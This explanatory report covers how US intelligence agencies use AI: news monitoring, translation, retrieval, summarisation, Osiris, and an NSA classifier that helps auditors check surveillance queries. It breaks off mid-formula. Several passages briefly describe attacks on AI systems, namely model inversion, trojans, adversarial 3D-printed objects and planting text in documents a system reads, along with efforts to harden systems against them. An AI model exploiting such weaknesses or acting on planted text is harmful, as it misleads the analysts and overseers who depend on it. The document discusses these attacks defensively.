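# AI in Intelligence Analysis: Its Uses, Its Security and Whether Analysts Can Understand Its Conclusions

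## What intelligence analysts do and why AI was brought in

Intelligence analysis turns the information a government gathers, some of it secret and much of it public, into judgements that officials can act on. Its purpose, according to Fingar (2011) in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, is to provide warning, reduce uncertainty and identify opportunities. In the United States, 18 organisations, known together as the intelligence community, share the work. They include the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and maps. By Fingar's count, the community had roughly 100,000 employees in 2008, about a fifth of them analysts. AI systems now do part of the job, mostly sorting, translating and summarising material before an analyst reads it.

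### From collection to a finished report

*How the IC Works*, the intelligence community's public account of its work, divides the process into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation. Policymakers first set priorities. Collectors then recruit human sources, photograph sites from satellites, intercept signals and gather open-source intelligence, which is publicly or commercially available material such as newspapers, broadcasts and databases. Everything they collect is called raw intelligence because nobody has yet examined it thoroughly. During processing, specialists make it usable by decoding messages, translating broadcasts, preparing images and putting human sources' reports into a form others can follow. Analysts evaluate the result, add context and write finished intelligence, which goes to the president, ministers and military commanders.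 The President's Daily Brief is one example. Evaluation continues throughout, and readers' questions often start the cycle again.

Some reports use a single type of collection. Others draw on every type available, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, calls these "all-source" in *What is Intelligence*. The all-source analyst combines the types into one judgement. Fingar gives the example of a foreign missile launch. Imagery analysts can estimate from experience how long a crew at a certain stage of preparation will need to finish. The all-source analyst uses that estimate in judging what the foreign government intends, and tells policymakers how long they have to prevent the launch or reassure their allies.

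An analyst has to decide whether each new report adds anything, whether it supports or contradicts earlier reporting, how far to believe it, and what it means. Deciding what it means is the hardest of these tasks to hand over to a computer. Fingar recalls a discussion of a programme that paid local militias to guard Iraqi oil pipelines. Officials measured its success by the number of attacks, and several were pleased that one section had gone more than six weeks without any. An intelligence analyst then pointed out that this section was not working, which was probably why nobody had attacked it. A computer could have kept the same accurate count, but it took a person who knew what the count was for to ask whether any oil was flowing.

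ODNI's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015) also requires analysts across the intelligence community to distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgements.

### More material than people can read

Fingar wrote in 2011 that the days when an analyst could read everything were long gone, and the volume has grown since. In 2017 Robert Cardillo, then director of the NGA, estimated that at the current, accelerating pace of collection, the country would need over 8 million analysts by 2037 to process all its imagery. That is about eighty times the intelligence community's entire staff in 2008. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, reported that Nancy Morgan, the community's chief data officer, said it had collected and produced more data in the past two years than in all the years before, and that it did not have enough people.

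Cardillo's figure of 8 million people assumes that someone has to look at every image, so it works better as an argument for letting machines look first than as a forecast of hiring. Fingar doubted that volume was the right problem to address. He thought it fruitless to add analysts and give each a narrower subject, because the need was to understand complex problems better. If he is right, a machine that reads more helps only if it leaves analysts more time to interpret, and one that mainly produces extra alerts for them to check could make things worse.

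### Classifiers and language models

Most of the uses described here rely on two kinds of AI system. One is the classifier, which assigns an item to a category or gives it a score. A programmer can write a classifier by hand as a set of rules, for instance to count certain words, but as Keselj explains in course slides on text classification, a program can also learn the task from labelled data. People first label a large number of examples, such as news reports marked "relevant" or "not relevant". In training, the program predicts the label of each example, compares its prediction with the human label and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. The trained program can then categorise new reports, usually with a score, and whoever runs the system decides how high the score must be to raise an alert. Its accuracy depends on the examples used in training. *The AIM Initiative*, ODNI's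 2019 AI strategy for the intelligence community, warns that a classifier trained on photographs taken from the ground may fail on photographs taken from overhead.

Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct. Recall is the share of the real cases that the system finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags.

Recall, precision and the false-positive rate can give different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 incoming reports matter, and that a classifier raises 180 alerts, of which 80 are right. Recall is 80 per cent, because the classifier finds 80 of the 100 reports that matter. The false-positive rate is only about 1 per cent, because it wrongly flags 100 of the 9,900 harmless reports. But precision is 44 per cent, so more than half the alerts waste somebody's time. Lowering the score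 needed for an alert would probably catch some of the 20 missed reports but also cause more false alarms. Accuracy, the share of all items labelled correctly, hides these problems. This classifier scores 98.8 per cent, while a useless one that never raised an alert would score 99. Reports that matter are often a small minority in intelligence work, which is a reason to be wary when an official describes a system only as accurate.

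A language model produces text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example the input is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the computer picks a word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.)

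Training starts with the same guessing game, using a vast body of text. The model predicts the next word, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the actual next word more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model on hundreds of thousands of questions with their answers, and other instructions, in a stage called instruction tuning. The user gives the finished model a prompt, which can include both a question and a large batch of documents, since models now accept tens or hundreds of thousands of words. The model produces a likely continuation of the prompt, and the likely continuation of a question is an answer.

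Likely text is often true, but nothing in this procedure checks that it is. A summary of fifty intercepted messages can read well and still contain a claim that none of them supports. Summaries are also harder to score than alerts, because precision and recall require a right answer, and a free-form summary has none until someone goes through it claim by claim.

### From Soviet cybernetics to the 2019 strategy

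American intelligence was studying AI long before it had much AI to use. In July 1964 the CIA finished a 67-page study of Soviet AI research, based mainly on openly published Soviet work (CIA, 1964). The CIA judged that Soviet research was about as advanced as American research and likely to progress at least as fast, because it had strong backing from the government and the Party. The CIA believed the Soviet leadership wanted machines that could help run an increasingly complex economy and society. These machines would help with decisions where the data were incomplete, or where they were complete but too much for human decision makers to handle.

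Fifty-five years later, ODNI described its own position in much the same way, saying that data had "long ago exceeded our collective ability to understand it". In the years between, interest had shifted from what a rival might do with AI to what the agencies could do with it themselves. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher who served in the CIA, notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that this later thinking focused on analysis and paid much less attention to recruiting and running human agents.

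The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released its "augmenting intelligence using machines" (AIM) strategy on 16 January 2019, according to C4ISRNET's *How the intel community could use machines and AI* (2019). ODNI wanted shared data and computing immediately, and the best commercial AI products soon after. In the medium term, it would pay for systems that combine several types of intelligence, and for "AI assurance", which covers whether a system works reliably and withstands attack. Its long-term aim was basic research into how machines might make sense of information in context.

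The document is unusually frank about weaknesses for a strategy of this sort. ODNI wrote that an adversary could exploit even the best models, and that fooling an algorithm took considerably less effort than building one. The leading machine-learning software had been made for science and had "no notion of cyber security". There was very little theory to predict when a system would fail. Models also become less accurate as the world changes from the data they learned from, so somebody has to keep monitoring and updating them. ODNI wanted systems that could show the reasons for their outputs "to both users and overseers".

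ODNI said in its plan that work on assurance had to proceed in parallel with the AI systems, and it listed some research on vulnerabilities among its immediate tasks. But its timetable made rapid adoption of commercial products a short-term objective and the main investment in assurance a medium-term one. An agency that kept to this schedule would be using the tools for some time before the main investment in defending them took effect.

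### The argument of January 2020

A year later, Defense One's *Spies Like AI* (2020) argued that the agencies were already using AI, but could not use it to its full potential until they had hardened it against attack and until analysts, policymakers and leaders better understood how it reached its conclusions. The article drew mainly on Dean Souleles and Jason Matheny. Souleles was chief technology adviser to the principal deputy director of national intelligence, the second-ranking official at ODNI, and was helping to put the strategy into practice. Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the agencies, and had since founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

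According to Souleles, AI was scanning the world's news, speeding up warnings to ships, and predicting which searches of its own intercepts the NSA would need to report to its overseers. This evidence is thin, because Souleles could not discuss everything he was working on and the article gives no error rates for any of the systems. It does show that intelligence agencies were already using AI by January 2020.

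He also named an obstacle to training classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. Image recognition had improved so much, he said, because Stanford and Princeton had published ImageNet, a collection of 14 million pictures that people had sorted into categories. The agencies needed their classified collections labeled in the same way, but they could not send secret material to the online crowd workers a company might pay to do it.

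Matheny thought security was the bigger problem. The best-known AI systems of the time, which beat people at the board game Go or recognised faces, had not faced adversaries spending billions to defeat them. "Current methods are brittle," he said. He mentioned model inversion, in which an attacker works out from a model what data it learned from, and trojans, which mislead a system from within. Defense One also described a 2017 demonstration in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fooled neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, with 3D-printed objects whose surface texture they had slightly changed. Matheny wanted the national laboratories to take a leading part in defence because the work so far had consisted of separate research projects.

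He said that most neural networks with high accuracy "are not easily interpretable". The reporter paraphrased unnamed national security leaders as saying that people who must defend their decisions to lawmakers cannot decide questions of war and peace based on the output of a system whose workings are opaque.

Both points depend on a contrast with business. The article suggests that a company has no adversary trying to spoof its system and cares mainly about the output, whereas an intelligence agency has hostile services working against it and committees of Congress asking how it reached a view. The difference is one of degree, since banks and email providers have fought fraudsters and spammers for decades, and American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit. But ODNI's strategy describes highly sophisticated adversaries with the same tools, their own data and experts from the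 same universities, and such an adversary may gain a good deal from a single well-placed deception. The committees can also ask about the reasoning behind a judgement long before anyone knows whether it was right. ODNI listed defence against adversaries among the areas where private firms had few incentives to invest. If that was right, the agencies could buy the capability but would have to pay for much of the work of securing it against attack themselves.

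The article's report that newer forms of AI were slowly replacing some neural networks is now out of date. It quoted Jana Eggers, chief executive of the AI company Nara Logics, who had switched to genetic algorithms in some of her national security work because their steps were easier to trace. The agencies have since adopted language models, which are enormous neural networks, so the opacity that worried Matheny has become a larger part of the job. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Ewbank, the CIA's deputy director for digital innovation until early 2024, describes a language model already in use in the agency's open-source platform. She too lists protecting American AI systems from compromise among the priorities.

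The 2020 argument has two conditions, hardening and understanding, but no test for whether either is met. Hardening could mean preventing a foreign service from planting text in the documents a system reads, tampering with the model before it is installed, or extracting secrets from it afterwards. A defence against one of these may not protect against the others. Understanding can also mean different things. An analyst wants to know whether to believe a particular alert, an auditor whether the system keeps making the same mistake, and a senator why the agency reached its judgement. Can any method identify what actually produced a model's output, or only give a plausible explanation? If analysts get a good explanation, will they notice when the system is wrong?

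## How AI scans the news and drafts reports

Knowing how an AI system processes its sources helps in judging whether an analyst understands its output. News monitoring is the easiest case to follow because the source documents are public. It is also older than the CIA. Favere (2024) notes in *Debating Open Source* that the Roosevelt administration set up a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service in February 1941, on the model of BBC Monitoring. Its successor spent half a century gathering and translating news from around the world. According to *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Open Source Center took over in 2005 and became the Open Source Enterprise, part of the CIA, in October 2015.

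By January 2020, AI was doing work there that human readers and translators used to do, Souleles told Defense One. He compared the job to reading every newspaper and watching every television news programme in the world, in every language, without knowing in advance what is important.

Souleles did not explain how the software works, but most news-monitoring systems follow roughly the same steps. An invented article can show what may go wrong at each. Suppose a regional newspaper reports, in Spanish, that a fire at a fuel depot in Cartagena has burned three workers and that the harbour authority has closed the port to tankers. The paper adds that the fire "habría sido provocado", meaning that someone reportedly started it on purpose.

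### From a newspaper page to a story

The first step is collection. Some programs check a list of news sites every few minutes and download anything new, while others record broadcasts and transcribe the speech. People choose the sites, and if they leave out a regional paper, no later step can make up for the omission. The collection may also lack subscription-only articles and corrections published after the download. A well-designed system stores the original text with its address and the time of download. These details begin the article's provenance, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. Favere, who spent 15 years at the Open Source Enterprise and its predecessor, writes that practitioners there argued fiercely over how much curation open-source data needs. She complains that the question hardly comes up in the public debate, which is mostly among people outside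 the trade.

The next step is translation. A machine-translation model works much like any other language model, except that it predicts each English word from the whole Spanish sentence as well as from the English words it has already written. The verb in this article needs care because Spanish newspapers use the conditional, "habría sido", for claims they have not confirmed. A good translation would say that somebody reportedly started the fire. If the model leaves out "reportedly", it turns a rumour into a fact, and the English still reads fluently. An average quality score would barely fall, because only one word in several hundred is missing. A test of translation for intelligence work would therefore have to check hedges, negations, names and numbers separately. Names also cause trouble later, because a Russian or Arabic name can be spelled several ways in English, and a search for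 one spelling may miss the others.

By evening a news agency has picked up the story and forty outlets have run it. A system that simply counted articles would now have forty reports of arson, all of which go back to one reporter. To find the copies, a program can cut each article into overlapping runs of five words and compare the runs:

similarity = runs that both articles contain ÷ all the different runs in the two articles

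If one article has 300 runs, another has 320 and they share 240, there are 380 different runs and the similarity is 240/380, or 0.63. The system's operator sets the threshold above which two articles are treated as copies. If it is too low, the system may discard the article from the one outlet that sent its own reporter and added a paragraph to the agency's text, and if it is too high, the system counts lightly rewritten copies as new reports. Translation makes copies harder to detect, because two English translations of the same text may share few five-word runs. Keeping every version and recording the shared origin is safer, because the analyst can then see that all forty outlets relied on one source.

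Anyone planting a story can now defeat this method by having a language model rewrite a report forty ways in a minute. One response is to look for machine-written text. The Next Wave's *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's technical journal, describes a detector from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Johns Hopkins University and the Defense Department. The researchers first trained a program on Reddit comments by a million users to turn a person's writing into a list of numbers that mostly reflects style. To detect a particular language model, they give the program a few samples of that model's writing and measure how close a new text comes to them. On text from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama-2, the detector scored 0.886 out of a possible 1, while an off-the-shelf detector from OpenAI scored 0.602. The score covers only false-positive rates of up to 1 per cent,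 which is a sensible limit because a detector that wrongly flagged more human-written articles would be little use on a large stream of news. But those three models are now old, and the researchers warn that machine writing may become as varied in style as human writing, in which case no general detector could tell them apart.

Classifiers then sort what remains. One assigns topics, such as "energy" and "ports". Another fills in a record of what happened, who did it, where and when. Spain and Colombia both have a port called Cartagena, so the program may record the wrong one if the article never names the country. If the translation has already dropped the word "reportedly", the event may be recorded as an "attack" where a careful reader would put "fire, cause unknown". Later steps often use the record instead of the article, so they can repeat its errors.

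According to Souleles, the NGA, the imagery and mapping agency, used natural language processing (software that works on ordinary text) and other AI tools to help notify ships of threats such as pirates, and of information that might change naval charts. The warnings draw on both open and classified sources. He said the tools shortened reporting times and let the agency use more data, but he gave no figures for either. Preparing a warning is easier than judging what a foreign government intends, because it mainly requires a hazard, a position and a time, all of which a person can check against the original report. But if the software confuses north and south in a latitude, the warning covers the wrong stretch of sea and ships could sail into the hazard.

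Clustering groups the articles into stories. A model converts each article into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a program groups articles whose numbers and dates are close. The analyst then sees one line for the Cartagena fire instead of forty. But the program may merge that story with one about a fire in another city named Cartagena, or split it in two when the coverage moves from the blaze to the arrests. New facts about a story the analyst has already dismissed are perhaps the easiest to lose. For example, one newspaper might report on the third day that the tanks held military fuel, and the program would file the article with the forty others about the fire.

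### A million articles a day

A classifier decides which articles deserve an alert. When few articles matter, most of its alerts can be false even if its false-positive rate is low. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000,000 articles arrive each day and 100 of them matter. A classifier with a recall of 95 per cent raises alerts for 95 of the 100. If its false-positive rate is 1 per cent, it also raises alerts for 9,999 of the other 999,900 articles. Analysts therefore receive 10,094 alerts, and precision, the share of alerts that matter, is about 0.9 per cent. At a minute per alert, checking them would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people each working an eight-hour shift.

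The general formula, where p is the share of articles that matter, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, is

precision = rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p))

In this example p is 0.0001, so false alerts far outnumber true ones unless f is about as small. At a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, the classifier would produce about 100 false alerts and 95 true ones, raising precision to about 49 per cent. For nine in ten alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 95,000 harmless articles.

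An operator cannot reach such rates just by raising the score needed for an alert, because that would also lower recall. A common remedy is to run a slower, more accurate model on only the alerts. If it kept 95 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, analysts would get about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the two models make unrelated mistakes. A vivid report of a fire drill that triggers the first model may well trigger the second. Grouping alerts by story also helps. If the 9,999 false alerts belong to 500 stories, an analyst can dismiss each story once.

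The agency can measure the system's precision but can hardly measure its recall. To calculate precision, analysts only have to record which alerts were useful. But the five missed articles are among 989,906 that nobody has read. If analysts read a random 10,000 of those, a huge effort, they would have about a one in twenty chance of finding even one. The agency could instead check whether the system raised alerts for events it learned of in other ways, but that leaves out any event that every channel missed. It is therefore worth asking how a high recall figure for a system like this was measured.

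### Finding the passages to answer from

The analyst who receives the Cartagena alert might ask whether there have been other fires at fuel depots this year. A language model's training ended before the fire, so it cannot answer from what it learned. With retrieval, a program fetches relevant documents when she asks and gives them to the model to answer from. If the program fetches the wrong documents, the model is unlikely to answer well.

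BM25, a search method from 1994, matches words and gives more weight to rare ones. A BM25 search for "arson at the port" could miss a passage about "a deliberate blaze at the docks". Embedding search represents the question and the passages as lists of numbers and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. It can match passages that share no words with the question, but it takes much more computing. SPLADE, a compromise from 2021, adds related words to both the question and the passages before matching words.

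Researchers from the NSA and several partner institutions compared these methods in The Next Wave. They used 120 questions and almost 11 million web pages that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had assembled for a 2024 competition. The organisers had split the pages into about 113.5 million overlapping passages of ten sentences. For each question and each search method, the language model GPT-4o wrote a summary from the top 20 passages. The researchers then gave the question and a pair of summaries to GPT-4o and to another model, Mixtral 8x7B, and asked which summary was better. Both models tended to choose whichever summary came first, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same summary was chosen both times.

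| Summaries compared, over 120 questions | GPT-4o's choices | Mixtral 8x7B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| BM25's passages in ranked order, against the same passages shuffled | 31 to 28, 61 ties | 34 to 36, 50 ties |
| Embeddings, against BM25 | 56 to 22, 42 ties | 56 to 25, 39 ties |
| SPLADE, against embeddings | 37 to 29, 54 ties | 46 to 27, 47 ties |

The results depended heavily on which 20 passages the model received and little on their order. Searching by meaning clearly worked better than matching words alone. SPLADE's lead over embeddings is less certain, because it was statistically significant only for Mixtral, and neither method did better in a separate comparison with automatically generated reference summaries.

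These results show which summaries two language models preferred, not how accurate the summaries were. The models saw the question and the two summaries but not the passages, so they could not have detected an invented detail that sounded plausible. The questions, such as one about telling a dog's age from its teeth, also had little to do with intelligence work.

In the competition, the best search method depended on how many of the top-ranked passages were counted. SPLADE followed by a second program that re-ranked its results had the best median precision and recall over the first 100 passages, which would suit an analyst who must be sure that nothing is missing. Embeddings with the same kind of re-ranking did better over the first five and the first twenty, and would suit an analyst who wants a quick answer. NIST had not yet released many of its results on the written answers when the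 article appeared.

The researchers also built two prototypes. One suggests how secret each part of a government document is. It retrieves the relevant classification guidance, then asks a language model to apply it and cite the rule. This could fail if it retrieved the wrong guidance. The other prototype answers questions about a large set of documents. It did well when a single document contained the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver. It struggled to list every product mentioned in the set, because the search might miss some and the model might not have room for everything the search found. Processing the documents in batches creates a new problem, because the model may never connect person A to person C if one batch connects A to B and another connects B to C.

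This weakness matters in intelligence work, where an analyst may be asking specifically how A and C are connected. Newer models accept much longer inputs, which should reduce the need for batches, but a longer input doesn't help if the search never found the document about B.

### Summaries and invented details

In the last step, the language model writes a summary with a citation after each sentence. Suppose the analyst reads that arsonists set fire to a fuel depot in Cartagena, injuring three soldiers. The citation leads to a real article about the fire, but the translation introduced the certainty about arson, and the summary changed the article's three injured workers to soldiers. Invented details like the soldiers are called hallucinations, and The Next Wave warns that supplying documents to a model does not necessarily reduce their number. A citation also does not prove that the article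 supports the sentence.

The NSA's researchers and their partners have been working on software that checks a summary against its source documents. It extracts the assertions from both, mostly as people, organisations and things and the relations between them, and then looks for assertions in the summary that have no match in the sources. It compares assertions in two ways. In the first, one model writes a question to which the assertion is the answer, and another model tries to answer it from the other text. If the answers agree, the assertion probably appears in both. The second method turns each assertion into a list of numbers called an embedding and calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. An experimental display marks direct matches in green, matches in meaning in purple and assertions without a source in yellow.

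A check like this might catch the error about the soldiers, though the embedding method could have trouble because "three workers suffered burns" and "three soldiers suffered burns" are close in meaning. But if the check used only the English text, it could not catch the error about the arsonists, because the translated article also states the arson as fact. Someone would have to check the Spanish, which is a good reason to keep the original beside the translation and to employ people who can read it. The researchers were still analysing their methods when they wrote, and gave no figures for how many hallucinations the software catches or how often it flags a sound sentence. They were also looking for signs of uncertainty in a model's internal numbers, but that research was at an earlier stage.

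A summary can be accurate and still not be what an analyst needs. Since 2022 an NSA laboratory in North Carolina has run an eight-week summer workshop whose long-term goal is to generate a daily report automatically for each analyst, like a personal version of the President's Daily Brief. By 2023 the organisers had learned that most analysts work in teams, and that an overview of the whole team's work was more useful than a fully personal report. By 2024, when 43 researchers took part and over half of them worked on summarisation, the daily report could also be a search engine, a memory aid or a chatbot. The organisers acknowledge that a cynic might see a well-defined tool turning into a loose collection of possibilities, but they reply that a tailored tool should let analysts see data in whatever way suits them. Both can be true, but the tool is hard to test while its purpose is undecided.

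### Osiris and what followed

Osiris is the CIA's system for summarising open sources with a language model. The fullest description is in *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026), a post on the intelligence blog UjasusiBlog, but it is weak evidence because the post does not cite its sources. According to the post, the Open Source Enterprise developed Osiris, all 18 American intelligence agencies share it, and it helped analysts summarise material but did not write reports. This fits Ewbank's account of a language model in the agency's open-source platform.

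Osiris seems to have still been in use in 2026. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the Special Competitive Studies Project's summary of a conference it hosted that April, mentions analysts using "tools like Osiris" to sort global data and identify missing information in public disclosures. It does not give the number of users.

The offices around it have changed more. The Open Source Enterprise had belonged to the CIA's Directorate of Digital Innovation. The directorate's head, Juliane Gallina, described the CIA as the functional manager of open-source intelligence for the whole intelligence community in *Creating the future of intelligence with DDI*, on the CIA's website. In June 2026 CIA Director Ratcliffe announced that the directorate had become the Directorate of Mission Systems and no longer had open-source duties (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He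 did not say in the speech who had taken them over. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was also reorganising, merging its open-source centre with the centre that exploits captured media while expanding its use of AI, Federal News Network reported in *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026).

In November 2026 hackers broke into an unclassified system for open-source intelligence, affecting the CIA and ODNI (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*). ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), a summary of the press coverage, adds that the agencies used the system to analyse news, satellite imagery and paid data, and that a source said the breach did not involve classified networks. That description would fit the platform behind Osiris, but also other systems. Even if a system holds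 no secrets, a foreign service could learn what American intelligence wants to know from a log of analysts' questions. Nothing in the reports suggests that the hackers took such a log.

### What Michael Ellis announced

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told the same conference that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said the next stage would be AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms, which would draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said. He expected that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents and the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

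A tool that drafts key judgements probably does some of the thinking, because key judgements are the conclusions of an intelligence report and many people work out what they think by deciding what to write. An analyst who starts from a draft is mainly checking a conclusion rather than forming one. Outsiders also cannot tell from the figure of 300 projects how many succeeded. Simple News Channel's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), apparently a repost of a Politico article, says that the CIA "tested" 300 projects, and some of those tests may have failed. None of the published accounts of the speech gives an error rate for any of the projects.

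Ellis also revealed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people were involved. Government Executive says only that the CIA used AI to generate the report, while SCSP, which hosted the speech, calls it "AI-assisted". Politico calls it the first "autonomous" report, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which cites Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no humans were involved, although its last paragraph says only that this "may be" the first such report.

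None of these accounts quotes the sentence in which Ellis described the report, so we don't know his exact words. Their direct quotations are about the future, including an assurance that the CIA would make sure "human beings are the ones making key decisions". The articles by Politico, The Decoder and Semafor all go back to one speech, so they are not three separate confirmations that the machine worked alone, and the wording became stronger as it passed from one outlet to the next. The host, SCSP, used the more cautious term "AI-assisted", but it was paraphrasing too. "No human involvement" is also vague, since somebody must have chosen the subject and given the system access to its sources, and a person may have reviewed the text before it went out.

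Legal Tech Monitor's *The silent revolution scaling the CIA's AI frontier* (2026), by a technologist who writes as a member of the audience, calls the first AI-generated report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, though no other account confirms this. According to the CIA's description of its offices, the Directorate of Operations collects intelligence from human sources, while the Directorate of Analysis writes the all-source assessments for the president. If the technologist is right, the report may have been a write-up of what a source had told the CIA rather than a judgement about what it meant.

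## How AI checks that surveillance follows the rules

Souleles also described an NSA classifier that goes through records of searches by the agency's staff and predicts which searches the agency will have to report.

The NSA calls such a search a query. It looks through communications that the agency has already collected. According to ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), which counts how the agencies use their surveillance powers, an analyst may enter telephone numbers, email addresses or the names of people and companies, alone or in combination. Suppose the NSA holds the emails of a foreign arms broker, and an analyst enters the address of an American engineer to see whether the two have been in touch. People argue about queries because, although they collect nothing new, they can find messages like the engineer's that probably nobody would have noticed otherwise.

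### What the law allows

The best-documented rules govern surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 let the government make American telephone and internet companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025. When a target writes to an American, the American's side of the exchange goes into the database too. Each year the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that mostly works in secret, reviews the agencies' procedures for choosing targets, handling the data and querying it.

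With a few exceptions, a query must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the query will find it, and design the query to avoid retrieving a lot of other material. If the broker named the engineer in a message about missile parts, that gives the analyst specific facts, but a hunch is not enough. If the broker first mentioned the engineer last month, a search of ten years of messages may be too broad. The standard protects foreigners as well as Americans.

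In 2024, Congress added rules for how the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searches Section 702 data. FBI staff must now write down a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching the data for information about an American. They must also choose to include the data in a search, because FBI systems may no longer include it by default. They may no longer search it solely for evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet disclosure duties in court cases.

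Section 702 was automatically repealed on 12 June 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, but court orders already in force continue until they expire. The court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of that approval. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate order based on probable cause for each target. Senior members of both parties wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met in January. But on 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), negotiators had not settled whether the annual defence bill would include the renewal.

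The main obstacle is disagreement over whether officials should need a warrant to search surveillance data for an American. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that they generally do. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the case as on appeal for the second time. CSIS's *Section 702* sets out the opposing view, that the government needs no warrant to read what it lawfully holds, just as the FBI needs none to get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. If a warrant is required, a judge will examine many of these searches beforehand; otherwise, much depends on the people who check them afterwards.

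### How people review queries

At the NSA, a lawyer must approve an American's name, number or address before an analyst can use it to search the content of Section 702 messages. The Justice Department later reviews every approval and ODNI reviews a sample. The Justice Department must also audit every FBI query about an American within 180 days.

An auditor uses the record of the query to review the search term and the written reason, check that the right person approved the query, and decide whether the stated facts made it likely to find foreign intelligence. That decision takes judgement, and two careful auditors could disagree. Every violation auditors identify goes to the court and to Congress. The court or the agency can order remedies such as retraining staff or recalling reports that should not have gone out.

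The FBI's workload has become much lighter. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall from about 480 a day to about 30 over 250 working days. The number of searches may be higher, because the FBI counts each search term once however often its staff use it. According to the fact sheet, the Justice Department and the FBI's own auditors reviewed all the queries, and 98.9 per cent of those the Justice Department examined complied with the rules. If that rate held for all 7,413, about 80 broke the rules.

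The Justice Department's inspector general arrived at a similar figure, 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. But he found that the FBI's auditing office was short of staff and being merged into another division, and he would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past". Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) is blunter, saying that the FBI closed an office that monitored abuses.

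A team of auditors can read 30 queries a day without a classifier, but these figures cover only the FBI's searches for Americans. The NSA's searches for foreigners have to meet the same standard and are presumably far more numerous. "We do a lot of queries," Souleles told Defense One. An agency that makes more searches than its auditors can read has to choose which to review, and a classifier could help with that.

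### The NSA's classifier

In the method Souleles described, a program trains on the records of past queries and the verdicts auditors gave them. It learns which features of the records tend to go with a verdict of "reportable", which presumably means a violation the NSA must disclose to its overseers. It then scores new queries, and auditors can start with those that score highest. Souleles said the aim was to speed up and improve human oversight, not replace it.

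This avoids a problem he raised about other uses of AI, the shortage of labelled secret data, because auditors have already produced the labels as part of their normal work. There may still be few examples of violations. If 1 per cent of queries break the rules, 10,000 audited queries contain only 100 violations.

Souleles did not say what information the classifier uses, whether the NSA uses it on Section 702 data or on other intercepts, or how many auditors rely on it. He said of its performance only that it could make its predictions "with pretty high accuracy". Even a useless classifier can be highly accurate when violations are rare, so we learn almost nothing from the phrase. An overseer needs to know how many of the violations are among the queries that auditors have time to read.

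### Ten thousand queries

Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts make 10,000 queries, 100 of which break the rules, and that auditors can read 500. If the auditors choose queries at random, they will find about 5 of the 100 violations.

Now suppose a classifier ranks the queries, and 80 of its top 500 are violations. Auditors find 16 times as many violations for the same amount of reading, though the other 420 queries they read comply with the rules.

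The other 20 violations are now among 9,500 queries that nobody has read. Auditors could check some of these at random. If there are N unread queries, k of them violations, and auditors check n, then

chance of finding at least one ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

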